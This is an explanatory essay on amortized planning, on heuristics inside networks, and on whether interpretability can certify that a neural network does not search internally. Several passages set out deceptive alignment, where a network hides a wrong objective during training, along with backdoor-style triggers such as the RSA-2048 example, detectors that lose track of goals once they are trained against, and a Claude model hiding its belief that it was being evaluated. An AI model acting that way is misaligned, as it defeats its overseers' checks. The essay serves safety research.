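# Amortized planning and certificates that a neural network does not search

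## Search, heuristics and amortized planning: the terms

A certificate of no search is a justified claim, based on the internal workings of a neural network, that the network does not produce its outputs by generating candidate actions or plans and comparing them against an objective. Some AI safety researchers want such certificates because they regard internal search as the mark of a system that could pursue a goal of its own. Amortized planning complicates this, because a network can learn from a very large number of a planner's answers to give similar answers without repeating the planner's work. It may then act with foresight without searching internally.

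### Four ways across a grid

The example is a four-by-four board, with columns a to d and rows 1 to 4 counted from the bottom. Thin walls separate some adjacent cells. A walker starts at a2 (S) and has to reach d2 (G), moving one cell at a time.

```
     First map            One wall moved
4    .  .   .  .          .  .   .  .
3    .  .   .  .          .  . | .  .
2    S  . | .  G          S  . | .  G
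1    .  . | .  .          .  .   .  .
     a  b   c  d          a  b   c  d
```

Two pieces of wall block the direct route on the first map. The shortest route takes five moves: right to b2, up to b3, right to c3 and d3, then down to d2. A few other routes are just as short, so every method breaks ties in favor of a sideways move.

Breadth-first search finds the route by listing every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on, noting for each cell which neighbour led there. When the program lists d2, it follows the notes back to the start.

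A walker with a stored table doesn't have to explore. Somebody runs the search beforehand for each of the 16 × 15 = 240 pairs of distinct start and goal, and records only the first move of each route. The walker looks up "from a2 to d2", reads "right", looks up "from b2 to d2", reads "up", and so on.

The walker could also follow a few rules. It steps sideways towards the goal's column, goes up along the wall if one blocks that step, and goes straight to the goal once it is in the right column.

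The last method spreads a signal outwards from the goal. Every cell holds a number, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In each round, every cell except the goal takes on nine-tenths of the highest number among the neighbours it has no wall against. After five rounds the signal has reached a2, with a strength of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and after six it has reached the whole board. The walker then steps to whichever open neighbour has the highest number. The textbook name for this is value iteration. When every move has a certain outcome, its update rule is

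new V(s) = max over moves a of [ R(s, a) + γ · old V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the value of cell s, s′ is the cell that move a leads to, R is any reward for the move itself (zero here), and γ is the discount (0.9 here).

On the first map, these four methods give the same move for each of the 240 pairs, so someone who only watched the walker could not tell which method was in use.

If the lower piece of wall moves from row 1 to row 3, breadth-first search and the spreading signal both find a new five-move route through the gap at the bottom. The table still gives "up" at b2 and "right" at b3, so the walker runs into the new wall and stays at b3. The rules take the walker up to row 4, across and down again, and it arrives in seven moves instead of five. But if a third piece of wall is added between b4 and c4, the rules leave the walker stuck at the top edge, even though the five-move route through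 row 1 is still open.

One could prepare a table for every possible map. The board has 24 borders between neighbouring cells, each open or walled, which makes about 16.8 million maps and some four billion table entries. At two bits per entry, the tables would take up about a gigabyte, which a phone could hold. A five-by-five board would need about 660 trillion entries. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) likewise notes that a network without any planning computation could learn the best action for every configuration if its training data covered them all, but that getting that much data is often impractical. In the paper's experiments on similar grids, standard networks easily learned the maps they were trained on but generalized poorly to new ones. A network with the spreading computation built into its layers did better.

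### Search, policy and planning competence

A system searches if, while running, it generates several candidate actions or plans, scores them against an objective, and chooses by the score. Most of the safety literature starts from a similar definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of elements such as outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but does no optimizing itself, because its designer did that. The paper's term for a trained model that is itself an optimizer is "mesa-optimizer".

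Breadth-first search qualifies under this definition, but the rules and the table do not. Hubinger and colleagues state that a model which learns the right output for each input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer. The spreading signal is harder to classify. It never lays out and compares routes, but each cell takes a maximum over possible moves, the objective is explicit as the number at the goal, and the method adapts to a new wall as well as breadth-first search does. It is similarly unclear whether a much-studied network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban qualifies. Hubinger and colleagues concede in the 2019 paper that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and some later disagreements about what a network is doing arise from the lack of one.

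A policy is a function from a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. On the first map, the four methods carry out the same policy in four ways. Planning competence is the ability to choose actions that are good because of their later consequences, by whatever mechanism. For example, the step from b2 up to b3 increases the walker's straight-line distance from the goal and is good only because of the moves that follow. All four methods show this competence on the first map. The mechanism starts to matter when the situation is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the method was prepared for.

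### Paying for planning in advance

Breadth-first search is a case of direct optimization, which computes a good answer afresh for each input. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, a direct optimizer finds the a that maximizes Q(s, a) at run time. Amortized planning moves that work into training. Training uses many situations and a planner's answer to each, and adjusts the parameters of a function f until the average error between f(s) and the planner's answer is small. After that, each answer takes one evaluation of f. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over many uses.

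The table is the crudest form of amortized planning because it has no answer for a map it does not contain. A neural network in the same role can generalize to new maps. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16, which searches, to evaluate about 15 billion pairs of position and move. This took about 8,864 days of engine time. They then trained networks to predict the evaluations, and the networks play without explicit search.

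Which arrangement will training produce? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let P be the total optimization effort available in training, N the number of situations that each need a policy of their own, x the effort the trained model spends on a situation when it runs, and f(x) the training effort it takes to obtain a model capable of x (a different f from the one above). Each situation then benefits from

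(P − f(x)) / N + x.

When the number of situations, N, is large, the training computation used to tune answers is divided among them, and a network that does its own search has the advantage. When N is small, or when far more computation goes into training a network than running it, they expect "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They call the assumptions questionable. Their mathematical model treats situations as having nothing in common, so it would not apply to a network that generalizes across them.

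A heuristic is a rule that responds to a pattern in the input and favours certain outputs, and is often but not always right. The grid rules are heuristics applied in a fixed order. They could instead add or subtract points for each move: "right" gains two points if the goal lies to the right, but if a wall blocks that step, "right" loses three and "up" gains two; "down" gains one if the goal lies lower. The move with the most points is then chosen. A system that combines many such rules, with no single procedure behind them, is a bag of heuristics. The phrase comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which examined how language models do arithmetic. For "226 − 68 =", one of the neurons it describes responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The combined effect of many such neurons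 gives 158 the highest score.

### Looking inside a network

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, a piece of a word, or a character in the description of a chess position) into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which a model can interpret as a riverbank once attention heads have brought in information from "water" and "fish" nearby. At the end, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more likely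 token.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass takes the same number of steps in sequence however hard the problem is. If each layer performed one round of the spreading signal, six layers would be enough for the goal d2 on the first map, but a bigger board would need more. For this reason, Tamar and colleagues set the number of rounds in proportion to the size of the grid.

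Interpretability researchers have several standard tools for finding out what happens in between. They look for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the network's performance on one task. They also train linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read information such as the distance to the goal from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe finds only what its maker was looking for, and that its success does not show that the network uses the information. A network that had merely memorized the 240 moves might well encode the distance to the goal as a by-product.

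Learning what a network uses requires interfering with it. Ablation disables a component by replacing its output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on some other input. Activation patching is more selective. It records the activations on one input, then inserts some of them while the network processes a second. Sharkey and colleagues describe patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris to Rome, the patched component helps determine which country the question is about. On the grid, one could insert activations from the first map while the network works on the second and see whether the move at b2 flips from "down" to "up". The logit lens applies the network's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows which answer scores highest at that depth.

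### What a certificate of no search would assert

A certificate that a network does not search would be a claim that, on every input in a stated range, nothing inside the network generates candidates, scores them and chooses by the score. An investigator can show that a network does search with one good case, by finding activations that represent alternative routes, changing them, and observing that the choice changes accordingly. To certify that a network does not search, the investigator must rule out even search mechanisms they have not found.

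Behaviour alone may give no information about a network's mechanism. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have exactly the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of input-output tests can tell them apart. Recording from one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The paper defines a "certificate" as a rule for stopping an experiment and asserting a claim, with probability at most α of asserting it falsely, whatever the mechanism. Let D be the information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. A certificate is possible exactly when D is above zero, and one that is sure to assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. With α at 0.05 and D at 0.01,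 that is about 300 trials.

Claims that a mechanism is absent look hard to certify by this measure. The nearest mechanism that would falsify "this network does not search" may be the same network with a weak or rarely triggered search added, and the closer that mechanism is to the original, the harder the claim is to certify. Narrow claims about which components perform a task can be quite easy to certify. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters.

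Probes have a similar asymmetry. If a probe gives different readings for two situations, the network represents them differently. But *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows that the network may still distinguish two situations with the same reading, unless the probe preserves all the information it reads. Matching an algorithm to a network can also be too easy. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), under mild conditions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the activations can be read in arbitrarily complicated ways, and near-perfect matches appeared even in networks with random, untrained parameters. So "implements breadth-first search" means little unless we specify which readings are allowed. Too liberal a standard would find search everywhere, while too strict a standard would make it trivial to certify that a network does not search.

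A good explanation in terms of heuristics does not settle whether a network searches either, because explanations tend to cover only part of what a component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token head". Across 150 ordinary text samples, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. The scores used to rank rival explanations are also unreliable. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared candidate circuits of equal size for a task about comparing years. The usual score ranked the circuit that reproduced the model less well above the better one in 4.4% of pairs when they filled in the missing signals from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they filled in zeros. Beckmann and Queloz stress that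 one model can run crude and sophisticated mechanisms side by side, so a model whose heuristics account for the easy cases may still use search for the hard ones.

Certificates for circuits already exist, but they guarantee much less. Those in *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantee that a circuit stays stable under specified changes to the data used to find it. The paper warns that readers could mistake such a circuit for a complete account of the model.

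People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what a certificate of no search would be worth. Some think the worst danger comes from internal search, so showing its absence would improve safety and be a sensible goal for interpretability. Others, based on the arithmetic results, expect networks to run largely on bags of heuristics. They think the certificate would often be true, and that researchers should study where the heuristics fail. A third group argues from chess that if a policy can learn a planner's answers and plan well in a single forward pass, a network could have a valid certificate and still be a very capable planner.

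## The case for certifying that a network does not search

People who want a certificate of no search mostly fear that training will produce a system that is very good at reaching the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard account of this concern in 2019. They argued that training can produce a network that searches even if no programmer intended it to, and that such a network may remain skilled in new situations without pursuing the objective its designers had in mind.

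### Skill without the right objective

Training scores a network's outputs by some measure, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. A network that searches also scores candidates by its own measure, the mesa-objective. Programmers write down only the base objective. Since training selects networks by their outputs, a network can end up with any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs on the training data. The problem of making the two objectives agree is called inner alignment.

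Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In those mazes, an agent that tries to reach a door earns the same rewards as one that tries to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might still head for the door, or it might get lost. They worry instead that it will navigate expertly to the red objects.

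The walker on the four-by-four board shows what search adds to the problem. Suppose the breadth-first walker and the walker with a table both head for d3 instead of the correct cell, d2, and somebody then moves the wall. The walker with the table gets stuck again, but the breadth-first walker finds a new shortest route to the wrong cell. A mesa-optimizer should behave like the breadth-first walker, because it computes each action from its mesa-objective. It might also take extreme actions, far outside its intended use, if those score highest.

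Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans plan for goals of their own, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison only as an illustration and don't expect the details to survive close scrutiny.

In the worst case, called deceptive alignment, a network with the wrong objective recognises that it is being trained and behaves well so that training does not change that objective. Good behaviour in tests would then not show that the network has the right objective, which is the main reason to look inside it.

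The argument assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote. They think it is reasonable but add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such an objective. If it isn't necessary, a policy that does not search could also pursue a bad goal in new situations, and the certificate would not rule this out.

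### Why training might produce a searcher

Their toy model, in which each situation benefits from (P − f(x)) / N + x, explains why search might appear uninvited. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training settles on the amount of run-time search, x, that makes the total largest:

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], with f(x) no larger than P.

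If f is smooth and each added bit of search takes more training than the last, the maximum lies where f′(x) = N, unless the training budget runs out first. In other words, adding search helps until one more bit of it takes N bits of training. For example, suppose the budget P is 10,000 bits and f(x) = 10x².

| Distinct situations (N) | Search per situation | Tuning per situation | Total | Total without search |
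|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 600 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Search is hardly worth having with 20 situations. With 600, each situation's share of the tuning is so small that search nearly doubles the total, and almost all of the training budget goes into building it. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in nature. Evolution could give plants only very simple policies for a varied world, while animals with nervous systems work out what to do as situations arise.

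The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that building a searcher takes the same effort whatever the value of N, and N is vague because there are many ways to divide an environment into situations. The computing power available at run time also limits x. The formula isn't much use for making predictions about any particular network, but it does give a reason to expect more pressure towards search as developers train networks on more varied tasks.

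Hubinger and colleagues list other pressures towards search. A general maze-solving procedure may take less space to describe than the turns of one long maze, so a preference for simple networks could favour search even if training contains only that maze. A network that has to predict people may need to reason about their plans, and could reuse that ability to make its own. Memory also favours search, because it lets a network save intermediate results. Other pressures work against search. A penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. So does building a search program into the system, because learning its own search would then improve the network's performance less. Gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, may also never reach a search procedure if a partial one is useless.

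In 2019 they thought that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations make this less obvious, though a network that runs without an external search program may still search internally.

### What extra computation does

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made a different argument in 2022. It concerns what happens when direct and amortized optimizers get more computation.

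A chess program that uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible moves and spends more effort on the promising ones. With more computing time, it searches deeper and may find a move unlike any it has played before, so its past behaviour does not bound what it will do. The only real limit is the time needed to search a tree that grows exponentially with depth.

An amortized optimizer has no search tree to extend, so in a new situation it does whatever its learned function returns. Its competence far from the training data therefore depends entirely on how well that function generalizes. Millidge thought that current networks almost certainly couldn't generalize arbitrarily far. Amortized optimizers also need many examples. In principle, an MCTS program needs only the rules of chess and enough computation, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games.

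Millidge then argued that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best solution, whatever it was, while an amortized one would reach the best possible estimate of the solutions in its data. If dangerous solutions are very improbable given the data, extra computation should make the amortized system safer, and the main remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly. Millidge also expected amortized systems to improve predictably, with few sudden jumps in ability. The safety of a powerful direct optimizer would depend almost entirely on its reward function, but developers could also make an amortized system safer by working on its data.

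This reassurance no longer holds if the learned function contains a direct optimizer. Millidge accepted that this could happen, because for some problems the best way to produce the answer a planner would give is to plan. Developers could then think they are training an amortized system and get a direct optimizer without noticing. A certificate of no search would be most valuable in this case because it would rule out a hidden optimizer. Developers would still have to worry about the data and generalization, which are hard but more familiar problems.

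Millidge thought strong search within a single forward pass was unlikely in the networks of the time. A direct optimizer typically needs many repeated steps and a way to branch, but a standard network has a fixed number of layers and no loops. Search across several passes looked easier, because a language model can write down intermediate results and read them back. Millidge was openly unsure about this, and expected advanced systems to combine direct and amortized optimization.

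Commenters disputed the point about architecture. One replied that people assume loops are necessary because they are thinking of search on graphs, and that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires. Networks without loops can compute a wide range of functions, some of which might amount to direct optimization. This reply seems right for the purposes of a certificate, because a fixed number of layers excludes a long search but not a short one. Six rounds of the spreading signal were enough for the whole four-by-four board.

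Other commenters disputed the claims about data. A reinforcement learning system generates its own data as it explores. With enough exploration, the data will include the dangerous solutions that a direct optimizer would have found, and removing them could be as hard as constraining the optimizer. Almost any task can also be described as modelling a distribution, so fitting that description doesn't make a system benign. And we can't infer from smooth improvement on familiar data how a network will behave on unfamiliar data.

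Newer models give a further reason not to rely on architecture. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This means that more of the work happens where nobody can read it, though it isn't evidence of search, since better heuristics could explain the improvement.

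### Proposals for checking

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) sets out eight levels of interpretability for researchers to reach. It distinguishes best-case transparency, which means understanding some chosen part of a network, such as an attention head, from worst-case transparency, which means answering questions about the whole network. Verifying that a network contains no dangerous optimization requires worst-case transparency. Researchers who reached the fourth level could reliably determine whether a network contains optimization anywhere.

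The fourth level is less demanding than it sounds, because the tools would only have to work on networks that ordinary training produces, and developers could choose architectures that are easier to inspect. At the fifth level, researchers could also explain why optimization developed during training. At the sixth, the tools would stay accurate even if developers trained against them. Suppose a tool reports that a network has a goal of getting gold coins, and developers train the network until the report goes away. Without the sixth level, they can't tell whether the network has lost the goal or the tool can no longer detect it. They would have the same problem if they trained a network until a search detector stopped detecting search.

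Hubinger points out that the fourth and fifth levels assume the network isn't deceptive, and researchers with only those tools can't check this assumption. A deceptive network wouldn't need to know how its activations encode its plans. It could follow a simple policy of behaving well until something very strange happens, and reconsider only then. Hubinger thinks tools that work on such networks would be extremely difficult to build, even harder than those for the sixth level.

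Hubinger's way around this is precursor checking, in which developers look for something that the bad behaviour requires and that is easier to detect, and keep it from ever appearing. The post's example is how far ahead a network plans. A certificate of no search would work the same way, because if deception requires search, a network that never acquires search never becomes deceptive. Hubinger warns that such a check fails if the bad behaviour can arise without the precursor. This is the weak point of the whole proposal, because it isn't clear that foresight requires search.

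Around 2020, Hubinger proposed a related agenda called acceptability verification, in which an overseer checks networks for some condition that makes them safe to oversee. The hope was to start with a weak network and reject any version that failed the check, so that no deceptive network could develop along the way. Hubinger usually had myopia in mind, roughly a concern only with the immediate task, so the absence of search is just one candidate for the condition. A researcher at ARC, an alignment research organization, describes a similar hope of monitoring training to detect structure as it enters the model.

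A ban on search might also make AI systems less competitive. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged plans by competitiveness as well as alignment. If the toy model is roughly right, search is likely to arise because it helps most on varied tasks. Developers most want general-purpose systems to perform those tasks, so a ban could make the systems less useful.

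### What the certificate has to cover

Written out in full, a certificate of no search is a claim of this form:

for every input x in X, every definition d in D, and every set C of parts of the network, C does not carry out search in the sense of d when the network processes x.

X, the range of inputs, has to include inputs that nobody can produce in a test. Paul Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored when he proposed the example. Testers can't write that input, but somebody might publish the factors later.

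Even without such tricks, testing gives weaker assurance than one might expect. Suppose a network passes n tests, developers then use it m times, and all the inputs come independently from the same source. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in use is

m / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean tests, the formula puts the risk over a million uses at almost exactly one half. A network that can tell tests from real use breaks the assumption behind the formula, and the true risk could be much higher. The certificate needs an argument from the network's structure to cover every input in X.

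D is the set of definitions of search. An investigator has to fix it in advance and state whether it includes borderline cases such as the spreading signal. The investigator must also specify whether search has to take place within one forward pass, because a certificate for single passes does not cover a model that writes out several plans and compares them in text.

The third quantifier covers the parts of the network, including those that nobody has explained. A search could be spread across several neurons or attention heads, so the claim has to hold for every combination of parts. A network with only 100 parts has about 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to inspect one at a time. The investigator therefore needs either a complete account of the network or a proof that the unexplained remainder can't contain a search.

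### How much of a network researchers can explain

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the aim of interpretability as something like a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and he thought the field was on the right track. An instrument like that might support a certificate that a network does not search. Since then, two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to build such an instrument. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but a complete account has proved difficult, and the team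 now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

Some of the newer tools work well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed that it was being evaluated but did not say so. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools that turn activity into text, though according to Lindsey's team they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They also can't certify that a network never plans, because even a thousand descriptions that mention no plan don't rule out a plan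 in some other activation.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about complete accounts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. A neuron can respond in a positive or a negative direction, which the essay calls its poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job, but the improvement is very large.

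That would not be enough to certify that Qwen3-32B does not search. The model has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so the unexplained 2–4% of their poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, while the spreading signal on the four-by-four board needs only 16 numbers. Even a network with no unexplained neurons could be searching. If each of 16 neurons held the value of one cell, each would have a single clear job, such as representing how close c3 is to the goal, but the search would lie in how the neurons update one another.

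Averages can also miss a search. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites a Goodfire result on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the models' prediction error by only 2.9%. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a short explanation of typical behaviour. But a search that ran on one prompt in ten thousand might be the one that matters and would still barely affect the average.

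Interpretability methods can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues point out that common interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a certificate of no search, the natural alternative is a network that behaves the same but does search.

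*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) accepts that evidence about a model's mechanisms can make deployment safer, but opposes making it the deciding test. It proposes combining formal checks and expert review with continued monitoring and the power to withdraw permission, and authorizing a model for a particular use, not in general. A certificate of no search could still count as evidence under this scheme, but developers would not need to explain the whole network before anyone could decide whether to authorize it.

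## The case that networks run on heuristics: arithmetic in language models

Some researchers doubt that a neural network usually contains a planner or any other single procedure. They think a competent network is mostly a bag of heuristics and handles new inputs by combining those heuristics in new ways.

Arithmetic is the best-studied test of this view. Heuristics seem unlikely there, because schoolchildren can learn an exact method that works for numbers of any length.

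### How Llama3-8B subtracts

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, an openly available model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Llama3-8B reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the answer to "226 − 68 =" in a single forward pass rather than one digit at a time. The researchers used only problems that the model answered correctly.

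They began by using activation patching to find the circuit, inserting a component's output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", while the model processed "226 − 68 =". A component mattered if this made 158 less likely or the other problem's answer more likely. A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position. After that, most of the work happened in the blocks of neurons that each layer has alongside its attention heads. To check the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations and computed its faithfulness:

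F = (circuit − baseline) / (whole model − baseline)

Each term is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, and the baseline is the model with every component's output replaced by its average. The circuit averaged 0.96 across the four operations. This is a high score, but it measures how close the correct answer's logit is to the highest logit, not how often the correct answer ranks first.

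Linear probes could reliably read the answer at the final position only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers examined individual neurons in those layers. A neuron has an activation h, which depends on the problem, and a fixed list of numbers v. A block of neurons outputs the sum

h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

Applying the logit lens to a neuron's output vector v shows which answers the neuron makes more likely. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

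Many of these neurons followed recognizable patterns. Some responded when the answer lay in a certain range, others when it left a certain remainder or matched a pattern of digits. Some responded to only one of the two numbers, and often passed on information for later layers to use. No such rule can pick out 158 alone, but a few together can. Suppose that four neurons each add one point to every answer that fits their rule:

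| Rule | 153 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 after division by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 120 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

No other number gets four points. The first rule belongs to a real neuron in Llama3-8B, and the other three are simplified illustrations of the same kinds of rule.

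An automatic procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics. That figure depends on a fairly generous standard. The researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and a neuron qualified if there was more than 60% overlap between the problems that most activated it and those the rule covers. Two ablation experiments provide better evidence.

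In the first experiment, the researchers disabled all the neurons of one heuristic type and retested the model on problems to which that heuristic applied. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. One would expect a partial loss if several heuristics support each answer, although some neurons also failed to respond to problems that their heuristic should have covered. In the second experiment, the researchers took one problem at a time, identified the heuristics that should apply to it, and disabled the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

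They also compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to find out why the model gets some problems wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so the errors don't seem to come from having too few heuristics. Instead, those neurons gave the right answer too little total support, because they responded too weakly or raised that answer's logit too little. The difference was slight and the sample small, so this explanation is less certain than the ablation results.

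Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training showed that its final set of heuristics formed gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would still implement heuristics at the end of training already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. There was no sign that heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm or that an algorithm was starting to replace them. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models neither use a robust algorithm nor memorize sums one by one, and that better arithmetic might require fundamental changes to training or architecture.

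### Local rules on an Othello board

A few months earlier, another group had reached a similar conclusion about the board game Othello. In each move, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from the move lists of random legal games. Its input never includes the board, but probes can read the state of each square from its activations, and editing those activations changes which moves it predicts.

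jylin04, JackS and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, investigated how the network works out the board. One of its rules is roughly this: if somebody has just played at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is, and later layers then correct the mistake. The group also found 610 neurons that detect, almost without error, arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Neurons in just three of the layers covered about 75% of the 1,036 arrangements that matter in the game.

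Ablations had smaller effects in the Othello network than in Llama3-8B. Disabling one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, it raised the probability by about 15 points, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. The group's best guess was that the network has only a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside it. About one in 10,000 of the network's top predictions is an illegal move, which a simple program for the rules of Othello would never predict.

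OthelloGPT's limited depth may have left it few alternatives to heuristics. As a commenter pointed out, the obvious way to reconstruct the board is to replay the game, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers. Its heuristics are therefore weaker evidence about what networks learn when a procedure is short enough to fit in their layers.

### Adding by turning dials

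Addition does have a procedure that fits into a few layers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains it using the example of a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, so the meeting ends at 1. Researchers had already found this method in small transformers that learned only this wrap-around addition.

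Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that general language models use it too. They examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, and Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama3-8B. They found that the models' activations represent a number a approximately as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

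where C is a fitted matrix that places these nine values among the model's activations. The first value grows steadily with a, and the other eight give its position on four dials of different sizes. A line combined with a single dial would trace an ordinary helix.

To add 36 and 59 on the dial with 100 positions, where each step is 3.6 degrees, the model adds angles of 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. The total is 342 degrees, which is position 95. The model can't read the dial exactly, so it could confuse 95 with 94, which is only 3.6 degrees away. The dial with ten positions tracks the last digit. On it, 6 and 9 make 15, which is position 5, and the neighbouring digits are 36 degrees away. The dial with two positions separates odd answers from even ones by half a turn.

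To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real activations for a with the nine-value approximation. In GPT-J, inserting the real activations into a run on a different sum raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. The approximation raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which makes it unlikely that the formula would fit any set of activations. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the final position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

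They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, though they suspect that the models use an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also say that the clock method may be one of several working together, since the helix of the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B. Their account is much stronger for addition than for arithmetic in general. On whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic compression of the activations.

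### Six months after August

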